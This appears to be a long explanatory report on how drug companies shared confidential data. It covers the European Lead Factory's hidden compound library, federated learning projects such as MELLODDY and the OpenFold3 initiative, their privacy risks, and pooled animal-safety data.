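Meeting rules work when scientists can do joint research without discussing their companies' compounds. The European Lead Factory, which the Innovative Medicines Initiative funded from 2013 to 2023, could not rely on them because its members had agreed to share the compounds themselves. Seven drug companies put about 320,000 compounds into one collection and let competitors, universities and small firms search it for possible drugs. Software and a small neutral team kept nearly all the chemical structures hidden.

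### Why companies keep their libraries secret

A screening library is a large store of compounds that a company can test against any new target. Robots put a little of each compound into one of hundreds of tiny wells on a plate, add the target and measure whether the compound affects it. Compounds that do are called hits, and chemists try to turn the best into drugs. McElroy, who was head of biology at the project's screening centre, writes in *The European Lead Factory* that these libraries contain hundreds of thousands to millions of compounds.

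A rival can learn a lot from one compound's structure, but a whole library would also show which kinds of chemistry the owner had explored and might reveal promising compounds that the owner had not yet patented. Companies therefore restricted their libraries to in-house use, according to *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*, a review of the programme.

This secrecy also hurt the libraries' owners. *The European lead factory* (Laverty, Orrling and colleagues, 2015), an account by people who ran or funded the project, points out that a company tests its library only against targets in the diseases it works on, so a compound that would have worked on some other target goes unused. No company's library covers enough of the possible chemistry either.

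Pooling libraries is worthwhile only if they differ, and companies cannot easily check this without showing each other their libraries. AstraZeneca and Bayer compared theirs, and in 2013 their chemists reported that the two collections had few identical or closely similar compounds. In 2015, AstraZeneca and Sanofi went further and exchanged 210,000 compounds directly. A deal between two companies is fairly simple, because each has only one partner to trust and can judge whether it is getting as much as it gives.

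The Lead Factory's first 12 lists of hits also suggested that combining libraries was useful. Laverty and colleagues report that the hits came fairly evenly from the companies' contributions. Some groups of similar hits included compounds from more than one company, which lets chemists compare related compounds to see which parts of a molecule matter.

### Seven companies and a shared collection

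The founding companies were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Janssen, Lundbeck, Merck Serono, Sanofi and UCB (Paillard, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016, *The ELF Honest Data Broker*). Thirteen academic groups and ten small firms joined them. Cambridge MedChem Consulting recalls on its European Lead Factory page that there was a lot of scepticism about whether 30 such different partners could ever agree on a legal framework.

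The first phase had a budget of €196 million. The European Lead Factory's *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (2019) breaks this down into €80 million from the Innovative Medicines Initiative, €91 million in staff time and other resources from the companies, and €25 million in similar contributions from the public partners. The partners also made new compounds for the collection, adding over 200,000 by 2018. Chemists inside and outside the consortium submitted more than 1,000 designs, and the consortium accepted 666.

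Each drug company contributed about 46,000 compounds on average. In return, it could test a limited number of its own targets against the whole collection (Karawajczyk, Orrling and colleagues, *The European Lead Factory*, 2017). The companies ran these screens in their own laboratories, so each received samples of its rivals' compounds. A chemist with the right instruments can often work out a compound's structure from a sample, so the companies had to trust one another not to analyse the samples, even though the structures were hidden in a database.

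A second phase began in 2018 with another €36.7 million. Two more companies, Grünenthal and Servier, contributed compounds, and the collection reached about 535,000.

### One screen, step by step

Software called the Honest Data Broker controlled access to the structures. An honest broker is a neutral third party that holds members' confidential data and releases only what the rules allow. Paillard and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that built the software, describe how it handled a screen. The numbers below assume a collection of 320,000 compounds.

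1. **Propose a target.** A researcher proposes a target and supplies a test for it. A committee of consortium experts and outside reviewers judges the science and checks that the Lead Factory has not already accepted the same target. A company can keep its compounds out of a particular screen to avoid a conflict of interest.
2. **Test everything.** Robots test the whole collection. The project team, which includes the researcher, sees how active each compound is and some calculated properties, such as its size, but not its structure or owner.
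3. **Narrow the list.** The team can order up to 1% of the compounds (3,200) for further tests. It must then choose no more than 0.1% (320).
4. **Show the structures to a few chemists.** A small clearance team of Lead Factory chemists sees the structures of those 320 compounds and picks up to 55. When a drug company is screening its own target, an expert appointed by that company does this instead.
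5. **Ask the owners.** Each company checks whether releasing any of its compounds on the list would conflict with its intellectual property. It does not learn what the target is or who proposed it.
6. **Release the hits.** The researcher receives up to 50 compounds, with their structures and test results, and learns which companies supplied them.

In the first 12 public projects, the work between the initial screen and the final list took 165 days on average. The lists contained 3 to 50 compounds, with a median of 46.

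The fifth step lets an owner stop the release of a compound it needs, but makes it hard to refuse just because a competitor is interested or the target looks valuable. The final list is only five compounds shorter than the one the owners check, which suggests that the designers expected few refusals.

### How the software prevented fishing

The team had to choose 320 compounds out of 320,000 without seeing their structures, and taking only the most active ones could have left it with hundreds of versions of the same molecule. The software therefore grouped compounds by their chemical core and showed how similar they were. It also showed how often a compound had been active against a broad class of targets in other projects, without identifying those projects.

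Some of these tools could have revealed the secret structures, because a user could upload thousands of known structures, search the collection for the most similar compounds, and look for exact matches. The software scored similarity from 0 to 1, with 1 for an exact match, but reported only which 0.1-wide range the score fell in. A compound that scored 0.93 looked the same as an exact match, so users could find useful related compounds without learning their exact structures.

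A team also could not choose again once it had submitted a list. Otherwise it could have looked at 320 structures, rejected them and asked for 320 more. The system's administrators did not belong to any project and could audit the software's records. Lygature, the Dutch foundation that coordinated the consortium, was responsible for confidentiality outside the software.

The limits applied to each screen, so the number of structures people saw could add up across screens. Public projects produced 98 hit lists over the two phases. If each clearance team saw the full 0.1% and no compound came up twice, Lead Factory chemists would have seen almost a tenth of the collection. They worked for the screening partners, not the drug companies, so this was less dangerous. The expert at a company that ran 25 screens of its own, however, could have seen up to 2.5% of the collection, including many of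 its rivals' compounds.

The owner's check could also leak information. If a company was asked to clear six compounds that all resembled known inhibitors of one type of protein, its chemists could probably guess the type of target. If the company refused, the clearance team would learn that somebody was interested in that chemistry, though not who. These leaks were small compared with opening the libraries, but the procedure could not eliminate them.

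### Who received the rights and the money

The researcher who proposed the target owned the results and had three years of exclusivity to develop them. According to its *Rights and obligations*, the Lead Factory also removed the hits from later screens so that nobody else could find the same compounds while the researcher worked towards a patent.

Researchers paid nothing in advance. Under the first-phase terms, set out in *Rights and obligations 2013-2018*, they owed money to the company that had supplied the compound only if the project advanced:

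| Event | Payment |
|---|---|
| International patent application | €50,000 (or one of two alternatives) |
| Application to begin trials in people | €250,000 |
| Start of phase 2 | €750,000 |
| Start of phase 3 | €2.5 million |

The developer of a drug that reached phase 3 would therefore have paid €3.55 million. The companies gained little from projects that failed early, but they did not have to agree in advance on what each compound was worth. In the European Lead Factory's second phase, payments went to the consortium's members for their contribution, and the consortium waived them for projects on malaria and neglected tropical diseases.

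The drug companies also had the right to make the first offer for a licence. The researcher could turn the offer down and look elsewhere, but negotiating could delay publication. Under the second-phase rules, reviewing a paper could take 50 days and protecting any inventions another 90. If a company wanted to negotiate, the talks could add nine months, bringing the total delay to almost 14 months. The delay was a significant concession for a university scientist, though a smaller one than giving up the rights.

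### What the screens produced

The table combines the Lead Factory's 2019 report with *Periodic Reporting for period 5*, published on CORDIS, the EU's research database. "Public" projects came from universities and small firms.

| | 2013–2018 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public targets proposed | 157 | 62 |
| Public targets accepted | 88 | 38 |
| Public hit lists delivered | 72 | 26 |
| Company targets put forward | 119 | 117 |
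| Company hit lists delivered | 89 | 79 |

The second-phase company figures include five targets from the Medicines for Malaria Venture, a charity. The first-phase total is slightly low because the companies still had 30 projects to finish at the time of the 2019 report.

These lists gave researchers more than 10,000 hits, according to the European Lead Factory's *A Decade of Collaborative Drug Discovery*. By late 2023, the work had led to nine patent applications, four start-up companies and three applications to begin trials in people. Two possible cancer drugs had reached phase 1.

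One of the start-ups, ScandiCure, came from the University of Gothenburg and used its hits to work on type 2 diabetes. It later made a deal with Servier, which was then outside the consortium. Another, Keapstone Therapeutics, began as a joint venture between the University of Sheffield and the charity Parkinson's UK, which put in about £1.3 million. Researchers at the University of Oxford used their hits to develop compounds against antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and another European project continued the work.

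The companies did laboratory follow-up on 29 of their first 89 hit lists, and 18 of the first 23 public projects had results that justified more work. The company rate is probably the better guide to how valuable the hits were, because a company had to choose between the new hits and its other projects, while public researchers could get follow-up chemistry from the Lead Factory for free.

It is harder to tell how much the companies gained from pooling, because they might have found some of these hits in their own libraries. The best evidence comes from targets where other searches had failed. Richard Mead, the Sheffield scientist behind Keapstone, said his group and many others had screened commercial and academic libraries without finding anything useful. Karawajczyk and colleagues also describe companies reviving projects where their own libraries had produced no attractive hits, but don't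 say how many.

*The European Lead Factory* (van Vlijmen, Pannifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews about 270 targets and 15 tests for effects on whole cells or similar systems. It reports that compounds with no activity in earlier screens were repeatedly active in new ones. This supports the original argument for sharing, since a compound its owner has never found useful may still be useful to someone else.

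Nearly all these accounts come from people who took part in the project and wanted it to continue. The project had produced no approved drug by the end of 2023, but that was too early to expect one. The consortium estimated that just getting from identifying a target to testing a drug in people typically takes seven to ten years.

The whole programme cost €234 million, or a little under €900,000 for each hit list in the table. That figure includes the cost of making the new compounds, which could have been used in many more screens if the library had lasted.

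### What the rules cost

Laverty and colleagues admit that the organisers were somewhat naive in expecting the offer of free screening to attract far more proposals than the 74 received by April 2015. The original plan allowed for up to 120 public screens, but the Lead Factory accepted 88 targets in the first phase. For the second phase, the call for proposals provided for 50 free public projects, and the Lead Factory accepted 38.

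One obstacle was that many university laboratories did not have a test reliable enough for robots to run on hundreds of thousands of compounds. Another was the legal terms that protected the companies' secrets. The proposal form was short, but the agreements behind it were long and complicated, and Laverty and colleagues say they could discourage academics. The system of rewards for people who designed new compounds was also so complex that it put off some outside contributors.

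The rule that a target could be screened only once protected the first researcher's exclusivity, but it also kept a second group with a better test or more money from screening the same target for the same effect. Removing hits after each screen had a similar drawback, since it took away compounds that had just proved active.

The Lead Factory ran more than 300 projects, and about two-thirds were the companies' own, although public money paid for a large part of the programme. The companies contributed compounds and ran their own screens, and their contributions were worth more than the Innovative Medicines Initiative's €90 million. But those contributions were mostly in kind, which makes their value harder for an outsider to check than a cash payment.

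### A boundary drawn one compound at a time

In most consortia, members decide in advance what to share. They might list the animal studies a project needs, or remove the structures from a report. The Lead Factory's members could not do this for 320,000 compounds, because they did not know which ones would matter until someone tested them. Instead, they agreed that a structure would stay secret unless the compound acted on a target, made the short list and passed its owner's check.

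The companies therefore never had to agree on whether a particular compound was precompetitive. Owners had to consider only the few dozen compounds on each short list, and by then they knew someone had a use for them. A company could also take part without trusting its rivals' judgement, because the software enforced the same limits on what those rivals could see in every screen.

The procedure worked partly because companies chose which parts of their libraries to contribute and could presumably leave out compounds from active projects. The Lead Factory is therefore good evidence that rivals will share large numbers of secret compounds under strict rules, but weaker evidence that they would share their most valuable ones. Its companies had to send samples and structures to a common store, whereas companies that later trained joint models kept their data in their own hands.

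A fully open library is simpler to run. EU-OPENSCREEN, a European research network, has 101,021 compounds and plans to publish all their structures and initial screening results, according to *MBC and ECBL libraries*. But academic groups selected those compounds from ones already available. Drug companies would have been much less likely to contribute their own compounds if the structures and results were going to be published.

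### After the public funding ended

The Lead Factory closed on 30 November 2023. The consortium had hoped to set up a foundation and keep sharing compounds for three more years, with charities paying for some of the screens. It could not find the other funding it needed, and CORDIS reports insufficient support from the partners. Two drug companies agreed to keep sharing compounds for another six months to finish a few projects.

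The companies still owned the compounds they had contributed, so the collection could not continue without their consent. The European Lead Factory's *FAQ* explains that several partners' priorities had changed. The companies may also have had less to gain by then, because they had already tested many of their targets against one another's compounds. Cambridge MedChem Consulting calls the closure "a real shame and a lost opportunity".

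Researchers kept their rights to the hits they had already received. In August 2026, the Lead Factory still said on its website that it hoped new funding would allow sharing to resume, but it mentioned no offers. It is unclear what happened to the physical samples.

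## How firms learned from one another's data without seeing them

Members of the European Lead Factory had to hand over samples of their compounds and rely on software and a neutral team to keep the structures secret. Federated learning lets several data owners train one model together while each keeps its data in-house. Ten drug companies tried this on a large scale in MELLODDY, a three-year project of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, and other groups adopted it in 2025 and 2026.

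### One round of training

A machine-learning model uses numbers called parameters to turn an input, such as a description of a molecule, into a prediction, such as whether the molecule will harm the liver. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit known results.

Suppose three companies start with the same model. Each adjusts its own copy using its own test results, then sends the new parameters to a central server. The server averages them and returns the average, and the companies start the next round from there. In federated averaging, a version that Google researchers proposed in 2017, companies with more data count for more. The formula for each parameter is:

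new w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here w₁ is the value the first company arrived at and n₁ is the number of compounds it used. In the example below, the parameter is how much a certain chemical group adds to the predicted risk of liver damage. It starts at 0.50.

| Company | Compounds | New value | Change | Change × share of compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
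| B | 3,000 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.06 |

The weighted changes add up to 0.08, so every company continues from 0.58. Company B's own compounds made the group look fairly harmless. Its model now also reflects the other companies' worse experience, although B has not received any of their results.

### What ten companies put into MELLODDY

The ten companies included Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. According to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), they had more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds, from more than 40,000 assays (laboratory tests of what a compound does). Most of the measurements came from quick screens that the companies used only as extra training data.

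*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the platform worked. The companies regarded their data as trade secrets because patents did not yet protect most of them. Even companies studying the same target usually tested compounds in different ways, so the project treated each assay as a separate prediction task instead of merging assays.

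The model had two parts. The trunk turned a description of a molecule into features useful for many predictions, and the head used those features to predict the results of particular assays. All ten companies trained one trunk together, combining their changes to it after every training step. Each company trained its own head and never shared it.

Before loading its data onto the platform, a company replaced each chemical structure with a "fingerprint", a list of numbers that records which chemical fragments the molecule contains. It also removed the names of assays and targets, so each assay appeared only as a numbered column. Only the company kept the file showing what its columns measured. The data stayed in the company's own cloud account.

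The platform also let companies share a head for tests they all bought from outside contractors, such as standard safety panels. Only companies that contributed data from those tests would receive the head. Sharing it would reveal little about a company's strategy, because no one can tell from a standard test which disease the company is working on.

### Hiding each company's update

Even if a company keeps its data to itself, the model updates it shares can reveal what it trained on. In a membership inference attack, an attacker picks a compound and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Oldenhof and colleagues report that such attacks were more than 90% accurate when the attacker had an individual company's update.

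MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, which hides individual updates but preserves their sum. In the example, suppose companies A and B secretly agree on the number 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 4. In each pair, one company adds the number to its weighted change and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 0.05 + 7 + 2 = 9.05
- B sends −0.03 − 7 + 4 = −3.03
- C sends 0.06 − 2 − 4 = −5.94

The three numbers look meaningless on their own, but they still add up to 0.08. In MELLODDY, each company also added a secret number that all the companies knew but the server did not, so the server could not read even the total.

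An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the whole platform. Each company's security experts then reviewed the findings and the code, and all the partners approved the platform. After that, at least three drug companies had to check any change to the code before it went into use. The companies could therefore inspect in advance much of what enforced the precompetitive boundary, whereas the rules at consortium meetings depended on scientists watching what they said.

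### A small gain for everyone

Each company used data it had held back for testing to compare the joint models with models it had trained alone. The joint models were typically 4% better at sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect. They could also make confident predictions for an approximately 10% wider range of molecules.

The first two percentages measure how far a model moved from its starting score towards a perfect one, so the gains are smaller than they may sound. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls the improvements modest and gives starting scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for sorting and 0.3 to 0.4 for estimating, where 1 is perfect. A company that started at 0.70 on sorting would have reached about 0.71. The review puts the gain in range at 12% instead of 10%.

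The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, processes and removes a drug. More data kept improving the models, but by less each time. Computing for the final year cost about $1.2 million, a small sum for ten large companies, though this excludes the staff time spent preparing data.

All ten companies said they saw benefits for some kinds of assay and intended to use the models. However, they evaluated the models themselves on secret data, so outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation, and slightly better predictions do not guarantee better drugs.

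By hiding each company's update, secure aggregation also hid how useful that update was. A company with poor data would receive the same trunk as one with excellent data. Oldenhof and colleagues note that measuring each company's contribution matters if members want to sell the model and divide the money, but that methods for doing so privately were still largely unexplored.

### Protein structures from active projects

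In 2025 a smaller group, the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, applied federated learning to data closer to the companies' current work. Its first members were AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). Apheris, a Berlin company, provides the software and coordinates the members.

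OpenFold3 is an openly available model that predicts the shape of a protein together with a molecule attached to it. Chemists can use these predictions to decide how to change a molecule so that it binds better. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive has more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more in their own files.

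The five companies trained OpenFold3 further on 20,167 private structures, then tested it on 1,056 others. According to Apheris' *alphafold is running out of data*, the share of high-quality predictions of how a protein and a molecule fit together rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The share that put the molecule in the correct position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The joint model beat the best public competitor by about ten percentage points on both measures.

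These gains, which look much larger than MELLODDY's, are measured from a different baseline. MELLODDY's figures show the improvement over what each company could do alone, whereas the OpenFold3 figures show the improvement over a public model trained without private data. Apheris says the joint model also beat every model trained on a single company's structures, which is the fairer test of whether cooperation helped. That result is plausible because each company had only a few thousand structures, but the business magazine Inc. Russia points out that the work had not been peer reviewed and that independent researchers could not freely test the model.

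Scheduling the training was difficult. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how each company ran 16 powerful processors for almost a month, and all five companies had to finish each step before any could begin the next. If one company ran 24 seconds late in each round, it would delay everyone by 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

The companies also had to agree on how to divide their data between training and testing. If one company tested the model on a structure that another had used for training, the score would be too high. Comparing all the files to remove close matches would reveal which of a rival's compounds resemble one's own, and *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, which deals with the same problem in MELLODDY, explains that even this information is sensitive. The OpenFold3 partners instead agreed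 on a standard for splitting their data without seeing one another's files.

The network now has nine member companies. In September 2026 AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson started AISB Bind, a joint model of how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* says the partners will also use large numbers of screening results for compounds that did not bind. Companies have little other use for most of these results, but training a model to distinguish binders from inactive molecules requires them. The partners expect final models in early 2027.

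### Other ways to train on rivals' data

*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a similar exchange that Eli Lilly runs itself, called TuneLab. Other companies can use some of Lilly's models if they let Lilly train those models on their data by federated learning. This is simpler than negotiating a consortium, but it puts a drug company at the centre instead of a neutral party. The article also mentions FAITE, a pilot in which Amgen and four other companies are testing federated learning on antibodies and other biologic drugs.

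The Antibody Developability Consortium combines federated learning with a trusted third party. AbbVie, argenx, Lundbeck and Takeda will contribute secret antibody sequences, and a contractor, Ginkgo Datapoints, will add public ones to bring the total to 10,000. According to Tech.eu's *Berlin’s Apheris and Ginkgo bring pharma giants together to train AI* (2026), Ginkgo will oversee production of the antibodies and test how easily companies could manufacture them. The members can train models on the full data set without seeing one another's sequences. Ginkgo presumably has to see them, so the consortium still needs an honest broker, as the Lead Factory did. Ginkgo will also run every test in the same way, which avoids a weakness of federated learning.

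A-Alpha Bio's Atlas Consortium goes further and has no secrecy among members (A-Alpha Bio, 2026). GSK and the other subscribers help design new experiments on how antibodies bind to their targets, and each receives all the results every quarter. Companies can accept this more easily because the experiments are done to produce shared data, although other members could still infer a company's interests from the experiments it designs.

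New experiments may be the only way to answer questions on which the whole industry has too little data. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) gives two examples: how drugs move through a living body and whether they work in patients.

### What the finished model can reveal

Secure aggregation protects updates during training, but members still receive the finished model. Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, tested whether someone could identify training compounds using only a model's predictions. They identified some, and found more by combining several kinds of attack. A company's training data could therefore be at risk even if the company kept its model on its own server and only answered queries. In the project Rodríguez-Belenguer and colleagues describe, companies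 exchanged finished models of mutation risk. These companies may face the problem more directly, since each recipient presumably knows whose model it has.

An attacker has to guess a compound to run a membership test on it, so they cannot simply extract a list of a rival's library. But a company that has just designed a promising molecule might badly want to know whether a competitor already has it. In MELLODDY, a successful test on the shared trunk would show only that some member had used the compound. If just one of the other members worked on that kind of chemistry, though, the attacker could probably infer which one it was.

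Changes in membership can also reveal which company owns a compound. If a compound shows up in the model before a company leaves but not afterwards, it probably belonged to that company. MELLODDY required every company to take part in every round, and Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts could let companies join or leave only in groups. Under the OpenFold3 group's rules, a company that was not ready could join a later cycle, which might reveal ownership in the same way. Apheris says it tests its models against attacks and that they do not leak sensitive information, but a vendor's assurance is weaker evidence than an independent test.

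A rival's areas of interest are harder to hide. If a company has never worked on a certain family of molecules but its new model makes confident and accurate predictions about them, the company can reasonably infer that another member has studied that family. Removing every such clue would make the joint model less useful and take away much of the reason to cooperate.

The strongest formal defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the final model depends very little on any one piece of data. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, reports that joint projects typically try to protect each participant's entire data set, not just single records. This is hard with only ten companies, because the noise has to hide the effect of removing perhaps a tenth of the data. The MELLODDY partners rejected differential privacy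 because it reduced the model's accuracy too much. When the benefit of joining is only a few per cent, even a small loss of accuracy could cancel it.

Secure aggregation did not reduce the model's quality. MELLODDY's companies also updated only a random selection of parameters at each step, mainly to save computing. This gave some extra protection, and Oldenhof and colleagues presumed that it reduced accuracy only slightly. Choosing a different type of model may also help. Krüger and colleagues found that networks which represent molecules as graphs of connected atoms leaked significantly less information, though they caution that their attacks may have been poorly suited to those networks.

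Contributed data are also harder to take back than the Lead Factory's compounds were. Mondaq's *Proprietary Data And Specialist AI* warns that data keep influencing a model after training, even if a contract requires everyone to delete the original files.

### Inference and competition law

A company could not satisfy competition law just by showing that its data stayed in-house, because rivals can also infer its plans from a shared model. If the model suddenly becomes very accurate for an obscure protein, and only one other member works on the related disease, the improvement may reveal that member's project. Under EU law, the main question would be whether this removed real uncertainty about the company's plans.

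The antitrust risk is probably small in most cases. A model that predicts liver damage does not reveal prices or launch dates, and knowing that some member has tested a kind of molecule does not show whether it plans to sell a drug. The withdrawn US safety zone for surveys, which required at least five providers and limited each to 25% of the data, is still a rough yardstick. The OpenFold3 group had five members, but AISB Bind has four. MELLODDY had ten, but companies with more data had more influence, so one very large contributor could still have dominated the result. No competition authority appears to have ruled on a federated model built by drug companies.

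Every company in an AISB initiative receives the model it helped to train, as the EU's research exemption would require, but outsiders do not. A small company with no private structures may have to keep using the public version of OpenFold3 while some of its largest competitors use a better one.

### An old boundary with a different effect

Federated learning mostly makes the old boundary easier to keep. The companies kept their structures and assay results as secret as before, without reclassifying them as precompetitive, and found a way to share some of the benefit of the data. Earlier, they could mask each report field by field or share only compounds that no longer mattered much.

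The OpenFold3 structures came from active drug projects, which most earlier consortia had excluded. A company can now use data from its current projects to improve a rival's predictions without showing the rival those data, so secrecy no longer necessarily prevents companies from using data together.

The model fits some definitions of "precompetitive" better than others. As a general tool for predicting how molecules bind, it would qualify under a definition based on the kind of tool, as long as every competitor can have it. The definition Collins and Woodcock emphasised would exclude it, because the members do not publish it. Unlike the SNP Consortium's public map, the model gives its members a lead over outsiders.

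## How the boundary moved as shared safety science matured

Federated learning let drug companies learn from one another's confidential data without disclosing it. In safety research, companies have also shared some confidential data directly. In 2006 they were sharing laboratory methods, and by 2025 they had pooled records from about 100,000 laboratory animals. They have sometimes become slightly more restrictive, however, and they remain almost as reluctant as before to share the structures of compounds that still matter to them.

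### From test methods to old reports

Members of the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium began by sharing methods in 2006, but they needed results to show regulators that the methods worked. By early 2013 the consortium had 18 member companies, which had identified seven signs of kidney injury in urine, according to Goldman and colleagues. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan "qualified" tests for these signs in animal studies, meaning they accepted the tests for a stated purpose. The Critical Path Institute says that members have shared data from more than 90 nonclinical studies and more than ten clinical ones to support this and later applications for qualification.

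In 2018 the FDA qualified a kidney safety score, which combines six urine tests, for phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers. It was the first safety biomarker the agency had qualified for use in people, and companies can rely on it in such trials without submitting the evidence again. The score can suggest that a dose is harming the kidneys of a group of volunteers, but the FDA did not accept it for monitoring individuals.

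The eTOX project, which began in January 2010, asked companies for more sensitive data, the toxicity results they had accumulated on their own compounds. Thirteen drug companies took part, and funding over seven years totalled €18.7 million, according to *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014). Most of the reports were on paper or in scanned files. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes how companies got them into a common database.

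Each company first cleared a report internally. Its staff or a contractor then copied out the results, and the company checked them and sent them to Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that served as honest broker. Confidential and non-confidential results went in separate files, and Lhasa kept the confidential ones in a database of their own. Companies sorted their data into four classes:

| Class | What other members received | Who could see the rest |
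|---|---|---|
| Public | Structure and all available data, which outsiders could also request | Nothing withheld |
| Non-confidential | Structure and toxicity results | The owner |
| Confidential | Toxicity results only | The owner, Lhasa, and model builders who signed a secrecy agreement |
| Private | Nothing | The owner, which could use the data to check the project's models |

The confidential class let a company contribute a study it might otherwise have kept private. A toxicologist at another company could learn that a compound had damaged rats' livers at a certain dose, but could not search for the compound by structure or identify it.

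In August 2014 the database held 1,403 substances from company reports, of which 515 were confidential, so members could see the structures of the other 888. Some of these were probably drugs already on sale, whose structures were public. But Briggs and colleagues say the donated data covered many more compounds that had failed to reach the market than marketed drugs. The database eventually grew to 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021).

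### Faster donations, more restrictions

eTOX's successor, eTRANSAFE, set out to discover when injuries in animals predict side effects in people. It could collect animal studies more easily because the FDA had required companies since December 2016 to submit them in one electronic format, the Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data (SEND). In eTOX, by contrast, curators had to match more than eight million entries to common terms, because companies and their pathologists described the same injury in different words.

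The industry also had its own project, BioCelerate, an offshoot of TransCelerate. In *eTRANSAFE*, Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) list BioCelerate with the two European projects as an example of collaborative data sharing.

Companies donated studies to eTRANSAFE much faster than they had to eTOX. However, at eTRANSAFE's midpoint, they had classified 91% of the donated data as closed to the other members. Lhasa held these data, but the scientists who were supposed to learn from them could not see them.

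This is a sharp drop from eTOX, where members could see the structures of 63% of the substances in 2014, but companies may not have become more secretive. The comparison is unfair because eTOX counted only data that companies had agreed to release in some form, while eTRANSAFE also accepted data they were not ready to release. Companies may therefore just have become more willing to deposit data they could not yet share. The newer studies may also have concerned compounds that still mattered to their owners.

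The partners explored "partial sharing" to open up more of the data. A company would release an entire animal study but remove the compound's structure and names, its target, its intended use, its results in tests for unwanted effects on other proteins, and the company's name. This is much like eTOX's confidential class. More than ten years after eTOX began, companies were still looking for ways to get their lawyers to agree to this kind of sharing.

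Pognan and colleagues thought that studies shared without the compounds' structures would still be useful. Researchers could use them to compare how often an injury occurs in rats and in dogs. Anyone who found a rare injury in the database could ask the owner for more information in confidence. The owner could also open the full record later, when the compound had become less sensitive, without having to find and convert the report again.

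### Pooled control animals

Every standard toxicity study includes a control group of animals that receive no drug. The companies in eTRANSAFE each wrote different rules on what to release, but all agreed that no one could use results from control animals to identify a compound or learn how it works.

These records may also replace some new animals. In a rat study with one control group and three dose groups of equal size, a quarter of the animals receive no drug. Toxicologists could do without that quarter if they could compare the dosed rats with a virtual control group, made up of similar control rats from past studies. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups* also puts the possible reduction in animal use in standard studies at up to 25%.

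eTRANSAFE began by collecting control data from four-week rat studies at five companies. A later European project, VICT3R, had records of 101,029 animals from 6,444 studies by December 2025, according to Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026), in *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*. Ten drug companies supplied the data used in their analysis, which calls them Company A to Company J. Masking the names is a sensible precaution, since even control records could show how many studies a company was running and in which species.

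Control animals from past studies are not always a fair comparison for new ones. They have to match in strain, sex, age and weight, and often in the liquid that carries the drug. Laboratory routines matter too. *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups*, for instance, examines how the anaesthesia protocol affects the salts in rats' blood. Toxicologists often use only the last five years of data because they assume conditions have not changed much in that time.

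Dammann and colleagues instead look for the most recent date at which a measurement shifted. Their method divides the record into periods, each with its own average, and adds a penalty for every extra period to avoid splitting the record over chance variation. Suppose that ten rats average 140 on a blood test before a certain date and another ten average 142 after it. Using a single average of 141 adds 20 to the total squared error, because it is off by 1 from the group average for each of the 20 rats. Toxicologists would use only the later ten rats if the penalty were 10, but would keep all 20 if it were 30.

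With the usual penalties, the analysis found too many changes in the companies' data, partly because rats in the same study resemble one another. An expert therefore chose a penalty that gave biologically plausible periods. So the size of the usable pool depends partly on someone's judgement, which outsiders may find hard to check when they don't know which company's laboratory a shift came from.

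Companies can already use virtual controls in early dose-finding studies, which do not need formal approval from regulators. For the studies that regulators require before human trials, companies still need to show that comparisons with virtual controls are reliable. According to *Analysis of rat toxicology studies*, companies, the FDA, contract laboratories, academics and non-governmental organisations met at a workshop in 2023 to evaluate the idea.

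### From safety tests to trials of new drugs

Companies also extended joint research to whether drugs work. Goldman and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the precompetitive space had recently expanded to include trials that first show a compound acting as intended in patients, and even some late trials. Their main example was the Innovative Medicines Initiative's antibiotics programme. In one part, partners would study how compounds get through the walls of multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria and run early trials of promising compounds. In the other, which dealt with drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, a dedicated network of investigators would run the late trials that companies need for approval.

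Goldman and colleagues describe the programme as supporting research and trials, still with the aim of getting new products approved. They do not mention any duty to give up patents on the antibiotics. The programme is therefore good evidence that companies will accept late-stage joint work when they have little commercial reason to invest, but not that they will give away the drug.

An Alzheimer's project made a similar distinction, letting companies share the work of finding trial participants without sharing compounds. *The European Prevention of Alzheimer's Dementia Programme* describes a €64 million partnership, also under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, that examined people at risk of the disease at 29 sites in ten countries. The partnership aimed to identify in advance who would qualify for an early drug trial, so that fewer volunteers would fail the screening.

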